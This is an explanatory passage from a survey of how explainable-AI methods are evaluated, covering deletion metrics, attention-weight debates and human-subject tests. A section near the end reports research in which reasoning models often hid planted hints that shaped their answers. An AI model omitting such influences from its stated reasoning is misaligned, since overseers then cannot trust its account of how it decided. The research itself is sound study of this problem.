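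Comprehensiveness also gives {b} and {b, c} the same 0.5. Once the income is removed, the job contributes nothing, so the metric can't show that the job mattered. The problem is worse when two features can stand in for each other, like parts A and B of the tiny network. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so each has a comprehensiveness of 0 even though the model uses both. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that redundant features can mislead any test that works by removal.

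Few metrics come with a threshold for a good score, so one recommendation is to compare explanations with random or naive ones. In the loan example, naming one feature at random gives an average comprehensiveness of (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.43. {b} scores slightly above that average and {a} scores below it.

### Testing a score for every feature

A feature attribution gives every feature a number, so a test can use the order of the features or the numbers themselves.

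Incremental deletion uses the order, since it removes the features with the highest attributions first. One common summary of the resulting scores is the area over the perturbation curve. *H-Sets* (2026), a paper on explaining image classifiers, gives it as

AOPC = [1/(L + 1)] × Σₖ [s(x⁽⁰⁾) − s(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k = 1 to L

where x⁽⁰⁾ is the original input, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k removals and L is the number of removals. A higher value means that the score fell sooner. For the applicant with all three features, L is 3:

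| Order of removal | Score after each removal | Falls from 0.9 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, a, c | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.1/4 = 0.525 |
| a, b, c | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.8, 0.8 | 1.9/4 = 0.475 |
| b, c, a | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 | 1.8/4 = 0.45 |

The order b, c, a puts the two features that contribute most together at the top, but it gets the lowest value because removing c after b changes nothing. Incremental deletion measures how quickly a ranking lowers the score, so it doesn't show which features the model combines.

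A program can also remove the least important features first, and the score should then stay high for as long as possible. Insertion instead starts from a blank or blurred image, restores the most important pixels first and measures how fast the score rises.

Infidelity uses the attribution numbers themselves. Yeh and colleagues proposed it in 2019, and Shanklin and colleagues write it as

infidelity = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

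where φ is the list of attributions, I is a change to the input, and E is the average over many such changes. The product φ·I multiplies each feature's attribution by the size of the change to that feature and adds up the results. This is the fall in score that the attribution predicts. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual fall, so lower is better.

Suppose that each change removes one feature of the applicant, chosen with equal probability. Removing each feature in turn lowers the model's output by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5. An attribution of (0.3, 0.5, 0.5) matches these falls exactly, so its infidelity is 0. An attribution of (0.3, 0.25, 0.25), which splits the joint effect of income and job equally, has an infidelity of (0² + 0.25² + 0.25²)/3, or about 0.04.

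A different check, which researchers call "completeness", reverses that result. It requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the score with every feature removed, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The attribution that splits the joint effect adds up to 0.8 and passes, while the one with perfect infidelity adds up to 1.3 and fails. Despite its name, the check has little to do with how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that some methods pass trivially because they satisfy the sum rule by design. Passing also doesn't show that an attribution divides the 0.8 correctly, since one that gives all of it to the guarantor would pass too.

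A metric's settings can matter as much as its formula. Faithfulness correlation removes fixed-size sets of features and correlates the fall in score with the sum of the removed features' attributions. For the attribution (0.3, 0.25, 0.25), the correlation is −1 if each set contains one feature and +1 if each contains two. The values are this extreme because there are only three features, but they show why a reported faithfulness correlation means little unless the report also gives the set size.

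### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

A surrogate makes its own predictions, so an evaluator can compare them directly with the model's. If g is the surrogate and f the model, then

agreement = (number of test inputs for which g(x) = f(x)) / (number of test inputs)

For models that output a number, researchers use the average squared difference instead. If a surrogate is meant to explain only one decision, they test it on inputs close to that case.

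High agreement can be easy to reach. If a lender refuses 95% of applicants, a surrogate that refuses everyone agrees with the model 95% of the time. Calculating agreement separately for each outcome reveals the problem, because this surrogate matches all of the model's refusals but none of its approvals. Developers also train surrogates to agree with the model, and Dembinsky and colleagues caution that a measure may stop being a reliable test once a method optimizes for it. Evaluators should at least measure agreement on inputs that weren't used to fit the surrogate.

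Rudin's warning that two models can agree for different reasons applies even when they agree on every realistic input. Suppose that, among the lender's applicants, everyone with a good income has a steady job and everyone without one lacks the other. An analyst fits the surrogate

g = 0.1 + 0.3a + 0.25b + 0.25c

to the model s = 0.1 + 0.3a + 0.5bc. The two give the same score to every applicant. But the surrogate treats income and job as separate advantages, and the model counts them only together. If an applicant with all three features asks what would happen if she lost her job, the surrogate's answer is 0.65 and the model's is 0.4.

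Some researchers therefore compare explanations of the two models as well as their outputs. They apply the same attribution method to both and measure how much the most important features overlap, or they compare the changes that would reverse each model's decision. In the loan example, removing one feature at a time would rank income and job highest for the model and the guarantor highest for the surrogate. This tests reasoning better than comparing outputs does, but it depends on an attribution method that is faithful to both models. Dembinsky and colleagues found 34 papers that proposed ways to compare outputs and only three that did so for reasoning.

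### Stability under small changes

To measure stability, a program makes small changes to an input, generates a new explanation each time and compares it with the original. It can report the average similarity or the worst case:

worst-case stability = minimum of sim(e(x), e(x′)) over the altered inputs x′

Here e(x) is the explanation for input x and sim is a measure of similarity. If four altered inputs give similarities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.35, the average is 0.8 and the worst case is 0.35. The average suits a lender that wants to know how stable its explanations usually are, but an applicant who gets the fourth explanation would care more about the worst case.

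The result can also depend on the choice of similarity measure. Suppose the attributions for debt and income are 0.41 and 0.40, and after a small change they are 0.40 and 0.41. The two explanations are almost the same when compared by distance, but their most important feature has changed from debt to income. A letter that gives only one reason would now give a different one.

Low stability can come from the model or from the explanation method. A faithful explanation has to change quickly where the model does, but Subhash and colleagues note that some methods produce explanations that change faster than the model. Reporting the change in the model's output alongside the change in the explanation helps to separate these causes, although the reasons for an output can change while the output stays the same. An explanation can also be highly stable and still be wrong.

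The test doesn't apply to a global explanation, which is the same for every input. If a method involves chance, evaluators can measure its consistency more simply by running it repeatedly on one input and counting how often it gives the same result.

### Size

How researchers measure the size of an explanation depends on its type. For a decision tree, they count branches or endpoints, or measure depth. For a rule list, they count rules or the conditions in each rule, and for a written explanation, they can count words. Some use the compressed file size in bytes, which works for any type.

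Attributions are harder to count because most methods give every feature at least a tiny score, so the size depends on where the cutoff is set. For the attributions 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, the size is 5 if the cutoff is zero, 3 if it is 0.1, and 2 if it is 0.2. Entropy avoids the cutoff by measuring how evenly the attributions are spread, but it is harder to relate to what a reader has to take in.

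Size is the easiest of these properties to measure, but it is the least informative about the explanation. A letter that cites only "account factor 17" has a size of 1, even if its reader doesn't know what that factor means. Counting features can't show whether a shorter explanation is easier to understand, because that depends on the reader.

### Overlap with expected features

Researchers measure overlap by asking people to mark the features they think should matter, such as the pixels that show a bird, and comparing these with the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues found that comparing explanations with a known or expected answer was the most widely proposed approach. They traced it to 119 papers, compared with 75 for deletion and related tests and 51 for size.

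Overlap measures plausibility when the expected answer comes from people. Some papers report it as faithfulness, which assumes that the model relies on the same features as people. For the husky classifier, a heatmap that highlighted the snow would have zero overlap with the animal, even though it would correctly show what the classifier relies on. In the constructed loan example, {a} has perfect overlap although the income and job contribute more to the score. A heatmap can also score well by accident. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a method that always highlights the centre will often overlap with the right pixels.

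Overlap can measure faithfulness if the evaluator knows which features the model relies on. The evaluator can apply the explanation method to a model that people can read, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they tested LIME on simple text classifiers, or create artificial data in which only certain features predict the answer. With artificial data, the evaluator still has to confirm that the trained model learned to use those features. Both test the method on cases chosen because the model's reliance on features can be checked, so a good result may not carry over to a large network.

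### Inputs unlike the training data

Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and deletion are all measured by removing parts of an input and recording how the model's output changes. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs has not been trained on images of birds with a grey square over the head. If its score falls on such an image, the square may have hidden information the classifier needed, or the image may be too unlike the training data. Hooker and colleagues made this objection in 2019 in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

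The loan example shows why strange inputs are a problem. If income and job always go together in the training data, a network could learn either s or the surrogate formula g, because both fit the data equally well. Which one it learns may depend on chance factors such as its random starting weights. But the comprehensiveness of {b} is 0.5 under s and 0.9 − 0.65 = 0.25 under g. The test correctly measures what the network does with an applicant who has a steady job and no good income, but no such applicant exists, so the result may reveal little about how the network treats real applicants.

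A program also has to replace what it removes. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much the choice of replacement matters by computing deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods, using an image classifier and over 2,000 photographs. The replacements included adding noise, using a single value such as black or the average colour, blurring or shuffling the area, and altering the image's frequencies. The ranking of the attribution methods changed with the replacement, so someone could choose a replacement that favoured a particular method.

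The way features are perturbed can change which one looks more important, even in a linear model, where the weights show what each feature does. Take two features with weights 2 and 1 and values 1 and 3. Setting each to zero changes the output by 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 3 = 3, so the second looks more important. Adding 0.5 to each changes the output by 1 and 0.5, so the first looks more important. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, gradient × input and integrated gradients are among the best-scoring methods when features are set to zero, and the plain gradient is among the best when noise is added.

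Insertion gave much more stable rankings than deletion across 11 types of filler, but Picard and colleagues don't consider it more reliable. About 80% of the insertion score built up while the images were still far from anything in the training data, whereas most of the deletion score built up on fairly normal images. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of filler, and they argue that it rewards whichever method makes the image resemble the training data fastest. They also gave the classifier images containing only filler. It should have rated all the classes about equally, since these images contained no information, but for most types of filler it confidently predicted one class.

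### Retraining and other replies

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which deletes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest in each training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network is trained on images with deleted pixels, unfamiliarity with such images no longer explains a fall in accuracy. If accuracy falls a lot, the deleted pixels contained information that the remaining ones can't replace.

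ROAR tests a retrained network instead of the one being explained, which can give misleading results. Suppose a lender's model relies on postcode, and income would predict repayment equally well. Removing postcode and retraining produces a model that uses income and is just as accurate. Postcode therefore counts as unimportant, even though the original model refused people because of it. ROAR measures whether a feature carries information that the data doesn't contain elsewhere. This helps compare attribution methods over a whole dataset, but it can't establish why a particular model refused a particular applicant. Training a new network for every method and every level of deletion also takes a lot of compute.

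*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes another weakness of retraining, which is that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the answer. If a heatmap outlines a bird and the program deletes everything inside the outline, a retrained network can learn to recognize the bird-shaped hole. Accuracy then stays high even though the program removed the right pixels. A later method, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each gap with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, plus a little noise. This makes the hole harder to see and avoids the need for retraining.

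Researchers now use ROAD as a ready-made answer to the objection. *Smaller is Better* (2025), which studies image models for vehicles, says that ROAD avoids the shift away from the training data. *H-Sets* makes the weaker claim that the filling technique minimizes the number of unfamiliar images. This is easier to defend, because an image filled in with estimates from neighbouring pixels is still not a real photograph.

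Picard and colleagues conclude that no replacement they tested both removes information and keeps images close to the training data. For example, blacking out a bird's head removes the head but makes the image look odd, while a gentle blur keeps the image looking normal but may leave the head recognizable to the classifier. Using another network to fill the gap didn't solve the problem either. The researchers propose a replacement image designed for each model, which produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer, and report that it balances the two aims better than existing replacements.

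*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* cites two further methods, F-Fidelity and GOAR, designed to make deletion tests robust to unfamiliar inputs. Its own method generates a new version of the input without the feature and compares the effect with that of deleting the same number of items at random. As of 2026, researchers have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. A deletion score is therefore best read as a comparison under one stated replacement. A ranking that holds under several replacements deserves more confidence than one that doesn't, although insertion's stable rankings show that stability isn't proof.

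### Where automated metrics are still weak

The number of metrics for a property is a poor guide to how well researchers can measure it. Dembinsky and colleagues link 18 of their 41 types of metric directly to fidelity (correctness and completeness) but find no accepted way to quantify it. They link only one type to efficiency and two each to coverage and consistency, but these properties are mostly simple to measure. Speed, for example, can be measured by timing the method. The exception is how many kinds of model a method works for, which had no metric.

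The main gaps in measurement are in the properties that concern readers. Dembinsky and colleagues leave composition and controllability off their list, and they consider context, the Co-12 property that covers a specific user's needs, too subjective to measure automatically. Metrics exist for size and plausibility, but they can't show whether an explanation is accessible or helpful.

Nauta and colleagues report, however, that some researchers prefer automated metrics because people tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations, so human ratings penalize methods that correctly describe a complicated network. This is a good reason to keep people's preferences out of a test of faithfulness, but it doesn't apply to context or controllability, which depend on the user by definition.

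Metrics also cover some types of explanation better than others. Researchers had applied 25 of the 41 types of metric to feature attributions, 11 to surrogates, six to concept-based explanations and only two to explanations in ordinary language. Dembinsky and colleagues think many of the others could be adapted, but nobody had validated them for that use. A lender that uses a language model to write explanations of its refusals therefore has few established tests for them.

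### Evaluation toolkits

Several software toolkits compute these metrics. One review from 2023 counted 86 metrics in 17 toolkits. The best known include:

- **Quantus**, which covers feature attributions and groups its metrics under faithfulness, robustness, complexity, localization (overlap with expected regions), randomization and formal axioms. *H-Sets* used its version of ROAD.
- **OpenXAI**, whose faithfulness metrics change the top-ranked features slightly and check that the prediction moves, then change the other features and check that it doesn't.
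- **Compare-xAI**, which runs functional tests of fidelity, stability, resistance to manipulation and simplicity, along with stress tests that measure how running time grows with the size of the input.

Toolkits save work and make it easier to repeat someone else's evaluation. Users still have to choose the replacement value, the number of features to remove and the measure of similarity, even if they do so by accepting the defaults. The toolkits' categories can also be misleading. For example, Quantus lists localization next to faithfulness, although localization measures plausibility.

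## Is faithfulness one property, and does it come in degrees?

Metrics of faithfulness can disagree about the same explanation, yet researchers often conclude that a method either is or isn't faithful. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg objected to such verdicts and called for judging faithfulness by degree instead. That requires a scale, and it isn't obvious that the existing metrics share one.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

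Researchers cannot directly compare an explanation with a model's true reasoning, so they test for properties they would expect a faithful explanation to have. Jacovi and Goldberg traced these tests to three assumptions, which they described without endorsing. Earlier loan examples violate all three.

| Assumption | What a tester treats as a sign of unfaithfulness | Loan example that breaks the assumption |
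|---|---|---|
| Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way | The method explains two models differently although they always agree, or a surrogate's decisions differ from the model's | One model uses income, and the other uses a job code that always matches income |
| A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar | Two similar inputs with similar outputs get different explanations | The model refuses two almost identical applicants, one because of income and the other because of debts |
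| Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently | Removing the parts that the explanation ranks highest leaves the decision unchanged | A good income and a steady job raise the score only in combination |

A failed test may therefore mean that the method misdescribed the model, or only that the model doesn't satisfy the assumption.

It is also easier to show that a method is unfaithful than to show that it is faithful. One pair of similar applicants with different explanations is enough to declare a method unfaithful, but showing that no such pair exists could require checking every possible input. Researchers have constructed counterexamples for one method after another, each time concluding that the method wasn't faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg saw this as a clear trend in the literature, expected the same result for any method, and considered the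 exercise unproductive.

### Must an approximation fail somewhere?

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information by definition. They conclude from the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some must share a hole) that the explanation and the reasoning will differ on some inputs.

A simple type of explanation can't fit every model, but it may fit a particular model exactly. Suppose a model takes two yes-or-no inputs and either approves or refuses, and an analyst explains it with a surrogate that uses at most one of the inputs. There are 16 possible models, because each of the four combinations of inputs can lead to approval or refusal. The surrogate can match six of them exactly: always approve, always refuse, and follow or reverse either input. For each of the other ten, it must be wrong about at least one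 combination.

An explanation can also leave out information without being wrong. "Your debts were above the limit" can be true of one applicant whose debts are 35% of her income and another whose debts are 60%. The letter is incomplete, because neither applicant could work out the figure from it, but it is correct for both. The pigeonhole argument therefore shows a failure of faithfulness only if a faithful explanation has to convey everything about the reasoning.

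The experimental record better supports Jacovi and Goldberg. Large networks respond irregularly to their inputs, and researchers keep finding cases where explanations of them fail. Nobody knows in advance which models can be explained in concepts that people understand. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful heatmap method for large networks, but they don't prove it impossible.

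### The dispute over attention weights

The best-known argument of this kind was about language models built on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and turn each word into a list of numbers. An attention mechanism gives each word a weight, and the model bases its prediction on the weighted sum of these lists. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heatmap of the words responsible for the output.

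In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, and whether different weights produce a different prediction. Both should be true if the weights explain the prediction.

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with the change in output after removing a word. They measured agreement using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In recurrent networks, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 for long film reviews and about 0.1 for posts about hockey or baseball. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65 for both. They suggest that the recurrent network causes the mismatch. The numbers it stores at one word's position can include information about every other word, so a high attention weight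 at "waste" doesn't necessarily mean that "waste" mattered.

Jain and Wallace then changed the weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. In one negative film review, the model gave "waste" a high weight. They found a different set of weights that concentrated on "was" and gave practically the same output. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the text-classification tasks, they could often find very different weights that moved the output by no more than 0.01. For hospital notes of patients with diabetes, however, changing the weights did change the prediction, which they think is because a few words in such notes strongly indicate the diagnosis.

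Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention weights don't provide meaningful explanations, partly because different weights can produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, rejected that argument but accepted the comparison of attention with other measures. Jain and Wallace had inserted the alternative weights by hand, separately for each text, and had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that a film review with 179 words has 179 weights and only one output, so many sets of weights can lead to the same result. Attention could therefore still be one explanation of the output, even if it isn't the only one.

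They proposed four tests of their own:

- *Equal weights.* They trained models that had to give every word the same weight. On the diabetes notes, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706. On news articles it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a model barely needs attention, changing its weights proves little.
- *Random starts.* They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. For diabetes notes from patients without the condition, the weights already varied a good deal between these models, which makes the variation that Jain and Wallace found there less striking.
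- *A trained adversary.* They trained a whole model to match the original's predictions while using different attention weights. Such models existed for all four datasets they tried, and were about as accurate as the original. On most datasets, though, the weights couldn't move as far from the original's without affecting the predictions as Jain and Wallace's experiment had suggested.
- *Guiding a simpler model.* They gave fixed weights to a simple model that sees each word without its neighbours, and measured how well it predicted.

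The table gives the F1 scores of the simple model.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anemia notes | Film-review sentences | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

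The original weights helped more than equal weights on every dataset, while the adversary's weights did harm on both sets of film reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that trained attention picks up something meaningful about the words. But weights can help another model by showing which words are informative about the answer, even if the original model relied on different words. The adversary is stronger evidence about faithfulness and partly supports Jain and Wallace. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say it should give pause to anyone looking for a single faithful account in attention weights.

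The two titles contradict each other, but the results in both papers vary with the dataset, and Jain and Wallace's also vary with the type of network. A single verdict on attention hides that variation, yet researchers have continued to give one. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) bases its "no" on studies of whether attention helped people understand a model, which is a separate question from whether the weights match the model's reasoning. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes a 2022 overview of the debate, according to which the answer depends heavily on the task. Other researchers responded to the dispute by trying to repair attention itself, and *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several of the modified forms.

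*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies why language models use words they have been told to avoid. It treats attention weights as a sign of where information is routed and warns against reading them as a direct indicator of what the model uses. In its hardest cases, the forbidden word received 1.1% of the attention when the model failed to avoid it and 1.2% when the model succeeded.

### Extent and likelihood

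Jacovi and Goldberg wanted criteria that would let a researcher call a method "sufficiently faithful" for practical use. They proposed assessing the degree of faithfulness for particular models and tasks, since a method might work for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. They also proposed assessing it for particular regions of the input space, such as a group of similar applicants. They left the formal definitions to other researchers.

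Their proposal asks for both the "extent and likelihood" of faithfulness, and a single percentage could measure either. Suppose that every decision by a lender's model depends on ten facts. Method A identifies all ten for 90% of applicants and none for the rest. Method B identifies nine of the ten for every applicant. Both identify 90% of the facts on average, but under a strict standard that requires all ten, method A is faithful for 90% of applicants and method B for none. An applicant who gets an explanation from method A also needs to know whether she is among the 10% for whom it fails. If method A fails only for one group, such as the self-employed, the lender can warn those applicants or use another method for them.

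A single test can produce both a yes-or-no result and a score. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) requires that, when a program alters two features by the same amount, the one with the larger attribution change the output more. It reports both a strict yes-or-no version and a rank correlation. An explanation that puts only the two least important of four features in the wrong order fails the strict version but still has a rank correlation of 0.8.

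### Do the metrics agree?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, used methods from psychological testing to check saliency metrics. A metric can't be a valid measure of faithfulness if it is unreliable, although a reliable metric may still measure the wrong thing. They tested heatmaps from four attribution methods and an edge detector on one network, which classified small photographs into ten categories. They scored the heatmaps by deleting pixels, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and by correlating each pixel's attribution with the effect of changing that pixel alone. They replaced pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

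They looked at three kinds of reliability:

- whether a metric ranks the attribution methods in the same order on different images
- whether the scores of different attribution methods rise and fall together from image to image
- whether different metrics agree about heatmaps from the same attribution method

For the consistency of rankings across images they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D₀/Dₑ

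where D₀ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. If the rankings disagree 80% as much as random ones would, α is 0.2.

Tomsett and colleagues found that the metrics could be unreliable for individual images, that implementation details could change the results significantly, and that the metrics they compared didn't measure the same thing. A method that wins on average may not be the best for a particular photograph. One attribution method could really be better on some images and worse on others, so inconsistent rankings don't necessarily mean that the metric is faulty. That explanation accounts less easily for different metrics disagreeing about the same heatmaps. However, the experiment covered only one network.

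More recent tests find partial agreement among metrics. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied 17 metrics to 13 explanation methods for document-processing models, using four models and eight datasets. They report moderate to strong agreement among several metrics of faithfulness and complexity, but judge two, infidelity and monotonicity, to be unreliable. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a predictor from each explanation and measures how well it reproduces the model. Within a single dataset and model, the setting in which someone would choose between methods, the resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.45 with those from the faithfulness correlation metric and 0.43 with those from infidelity. Both correlations are modest, and the larger accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks.

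A low correlation between metrics can't show which one is flawed, or whether any is. If infidelity correlates poorly with the rest, it might be measuring the same property badly or a different property well.

### Three metrics, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues count two metrics as disagreeing only if they are *rank-non-equivalent*, meaning that for at least one model score, one input and one pair of explanations, the metrics rank the two explanations' faithfulness in opposite orders. This excludes disagreements that come only from different units, since converting kilometres to miles never changes which of two roads is longer.

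One proof that no two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-equivalent uses a model with four yes-or-no features. The input has all four features and a score of 20. Removing each feature alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity uses the attributions themselves, while the other two metrics use only the two highest-ranked features.

| Attributions | Two highest-ranked features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
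|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. But keeping only features 1 and 2 preserves just 1 of the 20 points, while keeping only features 2 and 3 preserves 7. Removing features 3 and 4 together loses 19 points, although removing them one at a time loses only 2 and 1. The numbers in the table are exact, so more data would not make the metrics agree.

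One such case is enough to meet the definition, so this is another argument by counterexample. It shows that the metrics aren't interchangeable, but not how often they conflict on real models. The correlations in the recent tests are better evidence of how often that happens.

### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

To locate the source of these conflicts, Shanklin and colleagues write a metric as

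faithfulness = A[ℓ(ω)], for comparisons ω drawn from ν

Here ν determines the *comparisons*, the altered inputs on which a program runs the model. The *assessment rule* ℓ determines what counts as a good result for each comparison. The *aggregation* A combines the results into one score. They rebuild eight metrics in this form, and each rebuilt version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Five of them are:

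| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment rule | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The attributions should predict the change in score | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced, all of one size | Records the fall in score and the sum of the attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The named features removed | The score should fall | Mean of a single result |
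| AOPC | More and more of the top-ranked features altered | The score should fall | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only the named features kept | The score should stay high | Mean of a single result |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC share an assessment rule and differ only in their comparisons. But comprehensiveness and sufficiency are based on different interpretations of an explanation. If a lender gives income and job as the reasons for a decision, this could mean either that the decision depends on them or that they are enough to support it without the other facts.

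Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single relation, accuracy about the model's behaviour, but that it is incompletely specified. An explanation can be accurate or inaccurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of features or scores can be read as several different claims. Once an evaluator chooses the claim, the comparisons to make and how to aggregate them, the explanation has a definite score. They argue that the intended use should guide those choices, and apply the idea to credit notices.

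### Two rival readings

The metrics might instead measure different things under the same name. One researcher might call an explanation faithful only if the model's internal computation uses the features it names, while another might require only that removing those features lower the model's score. These are different standards of accuracy, and specifying one in more detail would not turn it into the other. Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight metrics use the same standard, because each checks a claim against the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs.

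That reply is weaker than it looks, because their framework admits only metrics that work in this way. It excludes ROAR, which retrains the model, and would exclude Adebayo and colleagues' test, which scrambles the weights. A researcher who cares about internal computation could accept all the results on the eight metrics and still say that none measures faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to feature attributions and lists of selected features, and for those their case for a shared standard is sound.

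Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict in the four-feature example even when calculated exactly. For these three metrics, that rules out the other rival reading, which is that all the metrics measure one quantity, each with its own errors, and that better procedures should bring the results together. Some other disagreements may still be measurement errors. If two evaluators want to know what happens when the model lacks a piece of information, and one blacks out the pixels while the other blurs them, they may be approximating the same thing badly. Shanklin and colleagues allow that differences caused by the choice of replacement could be either measurement errors or signs that the metrics measure different properties.

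Averaging several faithfulness metrics makes sense if they are noisy measures of one quantity, because their errors may partly cancel. If the metrics test different claims, the average doesn't test any of them. Many papers surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues reported testing faithfulness, but they may not have tested the same claim.

Faithfulness can come in degrees without having a single scale. An evaluator can say that one explanation has higher comprehensiveness than another, but not that an explanation with a comprehensiveness of 0.5 is more faithful than one with a faithfulness correlation of 0.4.

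### When a language model writes out its reasoning

Many language models now write out reasoning before they answer, and researchers ask whether this text is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Shanklin and colleagues set aside this use of "faithful", but it raises the same difficulty.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. They selected the cases in which a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was added, then checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged using the hint. They adjusted the results for switches that would have happened by chance. On average across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models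 date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

The 25% is the share of hint-driven answers for which the text admits the hint that researchers planted, not the share of the reasoning that the text describes accurately. A text might omit the hint but describe every other step correctly, or admit it and misdescribe the rest. The test detects an omission, so on the Co-12 list it is closer to completeness than to correctness. It also can't give a rate for ordinary questions, where nobody knows which influences the text should mention.

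Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a different test. They cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. This measures how much the answer depends on the written reasoning.

The two tests could rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model P acknowledges hints 80% of the time, but cutting its reasoning short changes its answer in only 10% of cases. For model Q, the figures are 20% and 70%. Someone looking for undisclosed influences would prefer P's reasoning, while someone trying to catch an error by reading the steps would prefer Q's, because Q's answer more often depends on what it has written.

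## What do tests with people measure?

Tests with people can measure whether model P's written reasoning is more useful than model Q's for a particular task. Participants might say whether they like an explanation, predict the model's output, look for its mistakes or make decisions with its help. In several experiments, explanations improved one of these results without improving the others.

### Three levels of evaluation

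Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

*Application-grounded evaluation* tests explanations with experts doing their real task. Loan officers might assess applications with and without explanations while a researcher counts the errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard explanations written by people as an important baseline for these tests.

*Human-grounded evaluation* uses lay people and a simplified task, so it is cheaper and allows larger samples. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. In *forward simulation*, they receive an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they also see the output and work out what would have to change to produce a different output.

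*Functionally grounded evaluation* uses no people. It includes the automated metrics for deletion, stability and size. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the property being measured. For example, counting the rules in a list is a reasonable test if someone has shown that people follow shorter lists better. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept it for immature methods and when experiments on people would be unethical.

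"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" argues that results at each level of evaluation should inform the others. It suggests building a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. Patterns in the table could reveal which properties matter for which tasks. Filling it would be expensive because every cell needs its own experiment.

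The levels don't separate what people report from what they can do. Human-grounded tests include both choosing the better of two explanations, which is a report, and forward simulation, which tests an ability. A researcher could also watch loan officers do their real job and record only how satisfied they were.

### Predicting the model's output

A test of simulatability has to rule out other ways of getting the right answer. A LIME explanation shows the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees the explanation of a case can read off the output. People can also guess the true answer, which works whenever the model is right. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their forward test to avoid both problems:

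1. Participants study 16 examples with the correct answers and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's output for new inputs.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the model's output for the same new inputs again.

The model was wrong on half of the new inputs, so participants who always gave the true answer would have matched its output 50% of the time. In a counterfactual test, participants predicted the model's output for an edited version of an input, before and after seeing an explanation for the original input.

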